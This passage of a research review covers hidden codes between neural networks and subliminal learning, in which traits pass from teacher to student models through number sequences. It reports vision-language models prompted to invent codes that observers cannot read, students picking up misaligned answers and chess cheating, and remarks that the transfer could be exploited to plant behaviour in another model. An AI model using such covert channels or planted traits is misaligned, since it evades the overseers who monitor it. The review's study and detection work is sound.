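The loss has no term for concealment. The code is faint only because the maps had to look real while the photographs had to be recoverable from them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as one in which a system met its goal without learning the intended translation. The two translators trained together throughout, and G's errors continually adjusted F, so the experiment shows that such a pair can develop a code, not that networks trained separately would share one. Chu and colleagues did not test whether a translator from another training run could decode the maps, though the trouble with the transplanted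 tree suggests that this might be difficult.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) proposes disrupting the hidden signal during training by adding weak random noise of about the same strength. This makes the faintest codes useless. Training may still reward the use of a code, though, because the map still contains too little information. The networks in *HiDDeN* learned codes that survive noise when they were trained with it.

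### Networks trained to hide one picture in another

In other work, concealment is the goal. Baluja (2017), in *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, trained three networks as a single system. The first turns a secret picture into more convenient features, such as edges. The second merges these with a cover picture to make a container, and the third recovers the secret from the container alone. The loss is

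‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖,

where c and s are the cover and the secret, c′ is the container, s′ is the recovered secret, and β sets how much the secret matters relative to the cover.

With β = 0.75, the container differed from the cover by 2.8 brightness levels per value on average, and the recovered secret differed from the original by 3.6. For comparison, Baluja overwrote the last four bits of every cover value with the first four bits of the secret. That gave larger errors, 5.4 for the cover and about 4.0 for the secret.

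The receiver recovers the secret only approximately, and the recovery depends on the secret being a natural picture. The capacity is therefore less than eight times that of the even-odd code, even though the secret has as many values as the cover and each value takes eight bits. For a similar system, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports an average error of 3.5 levels for secret photographs and 49.5 for secret pictures of random noise. Photographs are predictable, so a receiver can rebuild them from much less information than their raw size suggests.

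An observer who has the original cover image may be able to see parts of the secret image without a network. Baluja subtracted the cover from the container, the image in which the secret is hidden, and multiplied the difference by 20. In some cases, parts of the secret became visible. Adding a loss term that penalised any resemblance between this difference and the secret removed many of the traces but made some of the pictures worse.

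An earlier study by the same group, *UDH* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), gives the best evidence on whether a receiver can recover secrets hidden by a sender it never trained with. The study compared two schemes. In one, as in Baluja's, the sender adapts the code to each cover. In the other, the sender sees only the secret and produces a pattern that anyone can add to any cover. The researchers then gave each scheme's receiver the containers made by the other scheme. For at least some images, the shapes of the secret objects were still clear in the receiver's output.

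These codes were therefore not entirely private, although the two schemes used similar networks and the same kind of photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained three senders and three receivers together, hiding all three secrets in one cover image. Each receiver recovered its own secret fairly well without revealing the others. The senders had learned separate codes that used different parts of the high-frequency range.

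*HiDDeN* seems to suggest that trained systems can use more private codes. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell pictures with a hidden message from pictures without one. The detector was right 98% of the time when it had access to the exact model that had hidden the messages. When it learned from five models and was tested on pictures from a sixth, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The six models differed only in their random starting weights. The same detector scored 68% to 70% on three hand-designed methods. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each trained model leaves its own pattern of changes.

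This test measured whether an outsider can detect a message, not whether they can read it, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 result. The kind of message may matter too. *HiDDeN* hides random bits, and nothing ties a given bit to a particular pattern. In *UDH* the secrets are pictures, and the sender encodes each small area in roughly the same place in the container. An outside receiver that responds to fine detail could detect where the pattern changes, which would reveal an object's outline even if the receiver misread everything else. Running one *HiDDeN* model's receiver on another model's pictures would test this explanation.

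### Why these codes use fine detail

Photographs consist mostly of coarse content, so a fine pattern is easy to separate from them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is why the hiding works. They fixed the sender so that it only dimmed the secret to a tenth of its strength, and trained a receiver to restore it. The receiver did reasonably well with the dimmed secret alone, but failed when a cover picture was added, because it couldn't tell the two apart.

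Two other results support the explanation. In the 2020 experiments, removing the high frequencies from a container made recovery fail completely. When the cover was random noise, which is full of fine detail, the average error in the recovered secret rose from 3.5 levels to 98.

The 2021 paper extends the explanation to universal perturbations, which fool a classifier on most images. It argues that in both cases a network responds to a weak fine pattern and largely ignores a much stronger coarse picture. Zhang and colleagues combined the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another and showed the result to VGG-19, an ordinary convolutional network. With one filter setting, the network named the object in the fine part 20.4% of the time and the object in the coarse part 0.5% of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured the fine part, because the coarse part was so blurred that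 the network recognised only 10.6% of coarse parts shown alone, compared with 31.1% of fine parts.

Their comparison across categories is harder to accept. They ranked ImageNet's 1,000 categories by how easily a universal perturbation fools the network on them, and again by how well the hiding system recovers secret images from them. The two rankings had a cosine similarity of 0.74, which they interpret as a strong relation. But two unrelated rankings from 1 to 1,000 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, unless one first subtracts the average rank. The paper does not mention subtracting it, and if they did not, 0.74 is no evidence of a relation. The same applies to the similarities of 0.68 and 0.77 between these rankings and a ranking by frequency content.

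Zhang and colleagues also made single perturbations that both fool a classifier and hide a picture. With a limit of 10/255, these perturbations fooled five classifiers on 85.0% to 95.8% of images, and a receiver could recover the hidden picture with an average error of 9 to 14 levels. However, they trained the perturbations for both effects, so one part of a perturbation may fool the classifier while another part contains the picture.

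Frequency explains where an image can carry a message without losing it, but the receiving network also needs a rule for turning the pattern back into a picture. Two networks that are equally sensitive to fine detail can have different rules, and so can decode the same pattern differently.

### Receivers that never trained with the sender

A sender can also hide a message by changing only the image and leaving the network fixed. In *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) used a targeted attack to adjust a photograph until a fixed network's output matched the message. The attack had tens of thousands of targets, one for each bit.

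The receiver can be a network built for another purpose. With a decoder trained for steganography, each photograph of a face could hold 65,536 bits, one per pixel, with almost no errors and a typical change of about 2.7 levels. With DnCNN, an ordinary network for removing noise from pictures, 3.0% of the bits were wrong and the typical change was about 6.5 levels. DnCNN was not trained to read messages, but the sender could still write messages for it because the sender could compute its gradients.

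Anyone who has the same network can read such a message, and Luo and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train a similar network. They propose a secret key that generates a random pattern, which the sender and receiver add to the picture before running the network. At one bit per pixel, readers without the key got 22% to 31% of the bits wrong, depending on the collection of photographs.

Luo and colleagues conclude that such readers cannot extract the message correctly, but guessing would get 50% wrong. If a reader gets a share p of the bits wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of the information that still gets through is

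1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is about a quarter for p = 0.22 and about a tenth for p = 0.31. That could be enough to reveal a message with a lot of repetition, such as uncompressed text.

### Codes that arise in communication games

In a communication game, two networks have to agree on a code to win. The message is a symbol or a few words sent alongside the pictures, so an observer can see it but may not know what it refers to.

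*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied a game in which two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, communicate about a pair of pictures. The sender is told which picture is the target and picks one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the symbol and the two pictures in random order, and chooses a picture. Both networks get a reward if the choice is right. They could succeed by inventing something like words, with one symbol for beavers and another for telephones.

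Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar every pair of images was in the sender network's representation, did the same for the receiver network, and correlated the two sets of similarities. After successful training, the correlation was 0.98, but each network's similarities had a correlation of only 0.33 with those in the original image features. Two pictures of avocados that were similar in the original features (0.82) became dissimilar in the sender's representation (−0.27), while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone became very similar (0.94).

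The networks normally received 4,096 numbers per photograph, computed by a fixed image classifier. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these with random numbers, networks trained on photographs still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Making the other input the target changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99% of cases.

A very simple code would behave like this. The sender measures some property of both pictures and sends one symbol if the target has the higher value and another if it has the lower. A receiver that uses the same measurement will choose correctly whatever the pictures show. Such a code needs only two symbols, and the researchers saw the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols.

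In a harder version of the game, the sender and the receiver see different photographs of the same two things, such as two different beavers. Networks trained on this version succeeded 83% of the time on new photographs and 87% on noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that these networks did not capture the concepts either. That seems slightly too strong, because 83% is far above chance, so the symbol must have carried some information that holds for both beavers. The measurement may differ somewhat between categories without identifying any of them.

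The noise in this experiment replaced the classifier's features, not pixels, so the result provides little evidence about what the networks would detect in a noisy picture. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that most such studies use features from a fixed network, and therefore examine how the code relates to its input, not how the networks perceive.

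Bouchacourt and Baroni did not test whether an outside reader could understand the code. A network from another pair would probably fail at first, since nothing determines which symbol should mean "higher" or which measurement to use. But it could probably learn the code from a record of past games that included the right answers.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested outside readers. The players were already trained vision-language models, including GPT-4o from 2024, and had no further training for the game. The sender described one of ten pictures and the receiver had to find it, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The researchers told the sender to invent a code that an uninformed observer could not follow. GPT-4o, for example, wrote "Plo Rond Cen" for a light-blue flag with yellow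 ovals in the centre.

The experiment compared three kinds of reader. The first received the sender's word list. The second was told to invent its own code for the same pictures, without seeing the sender's. The third read the message as ordinary language. The table shows how often each found the right picture when GPT-4o was the sender.

| Reader | Pictures | Had the sender's list | Invented its own code | Did not know of a code |
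|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | Flags | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL | Photographs | 85% | 15% | 13% |

The middle column is the most informative because those readers had no agreement with the sender. A second GPT-4o still understood most of the messages, while Qwen2-VL did little better than guessing on photographs. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to similar architectures and training. But the matched players were copies of one model with the same weights, so they would probably invent similar codes when given nearly the same instructions about the same pictures. The experiment didn't test whether two separately trained models with the same architecture would understand each other.

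Results for a third model, Pixtral, are harder to interpret. It found the right picture only 12% of the time as an uninformed reader of its own coded messages about photographs. But it scored only 12% to 17% with ordinary descriptions, so its failure may have little to do with the code.

People could read some of the code too. Fifteen participants who knew nothing about the code matched 31% of GPT-4o's coded descriptions to the right flag, compared with 85% of its plain ones. The uninformed GPT-4o matched 53% of the coded descriptions, and Qwen2-VL matched 27%. Many of the invented words are shortened from English, so knowing English helps. In a description of a baseball player by another model, Llama 4 Maverick, "Hum" stood for a human and "Act-Hit" for hitting the ball.

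## Can a model pass on a trait through data that look unrelated to it?

The codes described so far arose because training or a prompt favoured messages that a receiver could read. One model can also influence another without that pressure, when someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. This is called distillation, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of large models. The student is meant to learn a particular skill, but it can also pick up habits of the teacher that no person can find in the training data.

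### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, tested whether a network can learn from wrong labels alone, without any perturbation of the images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, after which it had 63.1% accuracy on test images, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. Wallace then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

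In another experiment, a network that read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labelled small pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures read 91.04% of real digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit. The label "8" is wrong, but it shows that something in the dress's outline, perhaps a narrow waist between two wider parts, raises the first network's score for 8. From tens of thousands of such labels, the new network can learn much of the first network's rule for classifying digits.

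Wallace concludes that the mislabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues are also a form of distillation, in which information about the first network leaks into the training data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiments work across architectures, so the new networks must be copying useful features rather than weights. A half-trained network that links green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass a frog. A student network trained on that wrong label can learn the link, which is partly true of frog pictures.

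These positions are compatible, since one describes where the information came from and the other describes what it is about. They would conflict only if a network could always be copied from enough of its answers, with or without useful features. Engstrom and colleagues give two counterexamples. New networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations, although the labels matched the attacked network's predictions. Milli and colleagues could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers to random noise.

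However, a toy example of Wallace's indicates that one network can copy another without useful features, at least in two dimensions, where a few points determine most of the boundary. A small network memorised random labels for 32 points in a square, so there was no real pattern to learn. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, then gave the original label for 23 of the 32. Guessing would do that well about once in a hundred attempts.

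### Numbers from a model that favours owls

The students in those experiments were at least given pictures that had some bearing on the labels. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues removed even that connection. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model, a system prompt (an instruction placed before every input) saying that it loved owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this student tended to name the owl. Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for the passing of a trait from teacher to student through data with no visible relation to the trait.

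According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Training on numbers therefore does not by itself explain the effect, which also occurred when students were trained on computer code. Students of a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers, began to give them too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data.

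Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits, again with a teacher and student from one base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and on none of the others. Another teacher had learned to count letters, and training a student on its answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A third teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

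They also looked for a skill that the student could not already have. A teacher learned to imitate a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. Its student, trained on unrelated text, accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. But this worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). When it trained on the tokens themselves, the student learned to answer with four numbers, but they were no more accurate than a constant guess. The main French and chess results also used probabilities, which contain far more information about a teacher than one sampled number does.

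### A digit classifier that trains on noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, which is much easier to analyse. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times:

1. Create a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones that stand for nothing.
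2. Train a copy of it, the teacher, on handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
3. Show the teacher 60,000 images of random noise and record its three extra outputs.
4. Train a second copy of the original network, the student, to give the same three outputs for the noise.
5. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The students classified 55.28% of the digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. They had never trained on a digit, a label or a digit output. The teacher's training had changed its hidden layers, which also affect the extra outputs. When the students learned to match those outputs, their hidden layers changed in a similar way.

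### Why a shared start helps

Call the weights that both networks start from θ₀, and the teacher's weights after training θ₀ + Δ. For small changes, a network is roughly linear in its weights, so moving the weights by δ changes the outputs by Jδ. The matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output for the inputs in the student's training data. When the student begins, its outputs therefore differ from the teacher's by JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by

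step = η Jᵀ J Δ.

The product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · step = η (JΔ) · (JΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It points partly towards the teacher unless Δ leaves all the training outputs unchanged.

Suppose the teacher reached θ₀ + Δ by taking one small gradient step to reduce its errors on digits. Then Δ points in the direction that reduces those errors fastest, and any small step that has a positive dot product with Δ also reduces them. In this way, a network can learn to read digits by training on three meaningless outputs.

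An example with two weights shows how limited the guarantee is. Let Δ = (3, 1), let J = (1, −2) be the gradient of the single training output with respect to the weights, and let η = 0.1. Then JΔ = 1, and the student's step is (0.1, −0.2). The product of this step with Δ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, as guaranteed, but the second weight has moved in the opposite direction from its entry in Δ. If a trait of the teacher depended only on the second weight, it would have become weaker in the student.

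If the teacher instead starts at θ₀ + (−4, 0) and learns the same Δ, its output differs from the student's by −3. The student's step is then (−0.3, 0.6), and the product of that step with Δ is −0.3. Most of the difference the student is trained to reduce comes from the teacher's starting point, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, and it covers a single, sufficiently small training step. It makes no assumption about the content of the training inputs. Real students take many steps, after which the derivation no longer applies exactly. Over the roughly 290 steps of the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that the student's gradient had a positive cosine similarity with the gradient for reading digits on 78% of the steps, but the average similarity was only 0.0075. Two random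 directions in the space of the network's 270,000 weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.002 in size, negative as often as positive.

That slight agreement accounts for nearly all the learning, because the small contributions from each step add up, as tiny pixel changes do. When the researchers removed the part of each step that reduced errors on digits, the final accuracy was 10.14%, but the students matched the extra outputs as well as before.

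In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a similar linear analysis to explain why noise images work better than real ones. Noise activates the hidden layers broadly, whereas pictures of some other subject may barely involve the weights that matter for digits. They also report that the digit experiment works only when the two networks start from the same weights.

### Tests across different models

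The requirement is less strict in language models, although the first results suggested a firm rule. Dubiński and colleagues cite the earlier finding that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they found that the ability to count letters did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. The student answered 9.5% of the test items correctly, against 9.3% for its control, but Nemotron reached 80.9% when it trained on the task directly.

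*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions. The experiments used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose makers have released versions that differ in one respect at a time. Teacher models with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and student models trained on those sequences. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the size of the gain among those students.

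| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random starting weights, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
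| OLMo, different starting weights, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The results in every row are above chance, so a shared start is not necessary. It helps a great deal when that start is the finished model of which the student is a copy. Sharing only the random weights from before the first training helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the text did. The last column overstates the gains between different models because it leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after training so long that it damaged the students' language ability.

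Larger models show the same gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen teacher that had been prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each figure comes from a single training run.

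A trait may pass between models with unrelated weights because they have learned similar associations from similar text. If two models both weakly link certain numbers with dogs, a list with unusually many of those numbers would push either model towards dogs. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their sequences with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In GPT-4.1 nano, however, Cloud and colleagues had found that scrambling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. Tang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that Pythia and OLMo share links between numbers and traits.

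Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models in a second set of experiments, where the students wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the trait was much less hidden. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the trait passed from the smaller to the larger of two Pythia models once the researchers excluded animal names.

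*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes why traits pass more easily between related models. It argues that a prompt such as "you love owls" acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. For two versions of OLMo 3 that share a base model, the vector from either made the other's number sequences easier to predict. This did not hold across model families, where the same vector presumably represents something else.

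### Vision-language models that count shapes

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, included pictures in the student's training. They trained a teacher to always choose one kind of animal, such as the panda, when picking between two photographs. A control teacher saw the same photographs but picked that animal half the time. Both teachers then counted the coloured shapes in drawings of one to eight shapes and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. For a drawing with four shapes, one biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32 and the control wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32. Both answers are correct because any numbers from 25 to 49 were allowed.

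Students from the same base model trained on 8,000 of these examples and then chose among photographs of six animals. The largest effect across four models, six animals and two ways of generating the numbers was for the panda. A student of the panda teacher picked the panda 40.42% of the time and the control student 30.50%, a difference of 9.92 points. This preference was much weaker than that of the biased teachers, which picked their animal at least 98% of the time. When the panda teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always taking the most likely one, the difference fell to 1.58 points. Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, gave differences of 1.33 to 3.50 points in the model reported in most detail, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

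The effect for the panda grew from 3.17 points with 512 examples to 9.92 with 8,000, as one would expect if each example moves the student slightly toward the teacher. But more examples also meant more training steps, and other models showed no steady growth. When Hatami and colleagues trained only the first language layer, the student picked the panda 2.58 points less often than its control, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Either the effect can reverse, or separate training runs vary more than these intervals account for.

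Both students saw the same drawings, so the signal was in the numbers. The experiment doesn't show that a trait can be passed on through pixels.

### From number sequences to generated images

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models without pictures, then used pictures to test them for the trait. Their base model, Qwen3-VL, processes text and images in the same layers. They prompted each teacher model to favour one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles, and each teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences to train its students.

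The researchers then showed the students unrelated pictures, such as clouds, and measured how far the average representation had moved towards pictures of the teacher's favourite. They expressed this movement as a percentage of the distance between pictures of the favourite and pictures of comparable things. For 53 of 56 students, the representation had moved towards the favourite, by an average of 5.44% for animals and colours and 23.77% for patterns. It barely moved for students of a teacher without a prompt (−0.08%).

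The students were then used in place of the part of the image generator Qwen-Image that processes the prompt. A cat student raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature.", and an owl student raised the share of owl pictures by 7.9 points for "A creature of the night." The shares for colours and art styles rose by less than one point, and those for patterns fell slightly.

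Amjith and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the change, much of which is one constant vector that the student adds to every token. This weak, uniform shift can change which animal the student produces for an open request. But the colour of a dress depends mainly on the representation of the word "dress", which the shift alters too little to change the colour.

A teacher model may pass on a topic more than a preference. Students of a teacher that hated cats still named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 3% of answers if their teacher hated it and 65% if their teacher loved it.

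### Neighbouring traits, and how to find an unknown one

The signal often does not single out the teacher's exact animal or colour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much a student's probability rose for each of 30 possible answers, not just the teacher's. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. If the gains were random, that would happen in about 870 cases, so the teacher's answer came out on top more often than chance would predict. But the gains also clustered among related answers, such as colours of similar hue, in all 30 combinations of model, trait and data tested. Checking a student only for its teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what it picked up.

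Usually nobody knows which trait to check for, and filters that search the data for mentions of it find nothing. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. They have one suspect teacher write data for several different tasks, train a separate student on each, and record how each student's weights changed. The skill needed differs from task to task, while the trait should leave about the same mark every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

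S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S holds the variances and covariances of the changes across the tasks.

Suppose four students move by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a direction for some skill. The average is larger for the skill (4) than for the trait (1). But the skill's variance is 4 and the trait's is 0.01, so dividing each average by its variance gives 1 for the skill and 100 for the trait. The same division gave the fragile measurement B its large weight in the earlier two-measurement example.

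Exaggerating the direction in a student's weights makes the trait show up in its answers, and removing the direction suppresses the trait. For animal preferences, Egan and colleagues report that removal hardly affected performance on the tasks. However, the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and it misses a trait that shows up strongly on some tasks and weakly on others.

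Amjith and colleagues' method needs only one student. It compares the student's weight changes with the direction for each of 12,688 English words and ranks the words. The trait came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. These traits included colours that never appeared in generated images. When the teacher's trait was hatred of something, that thing did not reach the top ten for any of 19 students. Words such as "coward" and "stressful" came first instead, so an auditor could at least tell that something was wrong.

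### Shared data and shared weights

A network can learn from both non-robust features and subliminal signals in data that look meaningless or wrong to people, but the two contain different kinds of evidence. A perturbation towards "cat" can contain evidence about cats, so a network with different starting weights can learn from it. The owl teacher's numbers contain evidence about the teacher rather than about owls, and how they affect a student depends on the student's own weights.

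The digit classifier is the extreme case because its three extra outputs depend on random weights that training never tied to anything, so a network with other weights has no basis for interpreting them. Language models, by contrast, have all learned to use numbers from human text. This may be why a little of the trait passes between Qwen and Llama but, according to Li and colleagues, none passes between digit classifiers with different initial weights. If so, the small part that passes between language models is closer to a non-robust feature, since it too would come from shared data.

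The contrast suggests repeating the fixed-shift experiment with students that have the same starting weights as the network that made the perturbations. The networks that learned from the mislabelled image sets of 2019 started from scratch. Any accuracy the new students gained over networks that started from scratch would come from information about the network that made the perturbations, not about photographs.

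### Accident or message

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student without adapting its outputs to that student. Training adapted CycleGAN's code to its receiver, but the owl teacher generates the same numbers whether or not a student ever trains on them, and nothing the student learns affects the teacher. Replacing the receiver and training further should therefore change the outputs of a sender like CycleGAN to suit the new receiver, but leave an ordinary teacher's outputs unchanged.

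Someone could still exploit this accidental transfer to plant a behaviour in another model. They could strengthen any signal as Dubiński and colleagues did in the French experiment, by keeping only the half of the teacher's answers that were most typical of it. This would be a far slower way to send messages than the even-odd code. When the student trained on the numbers themselves rather than on probabilities, it gave its first French answer only after about 3.4 million examples.
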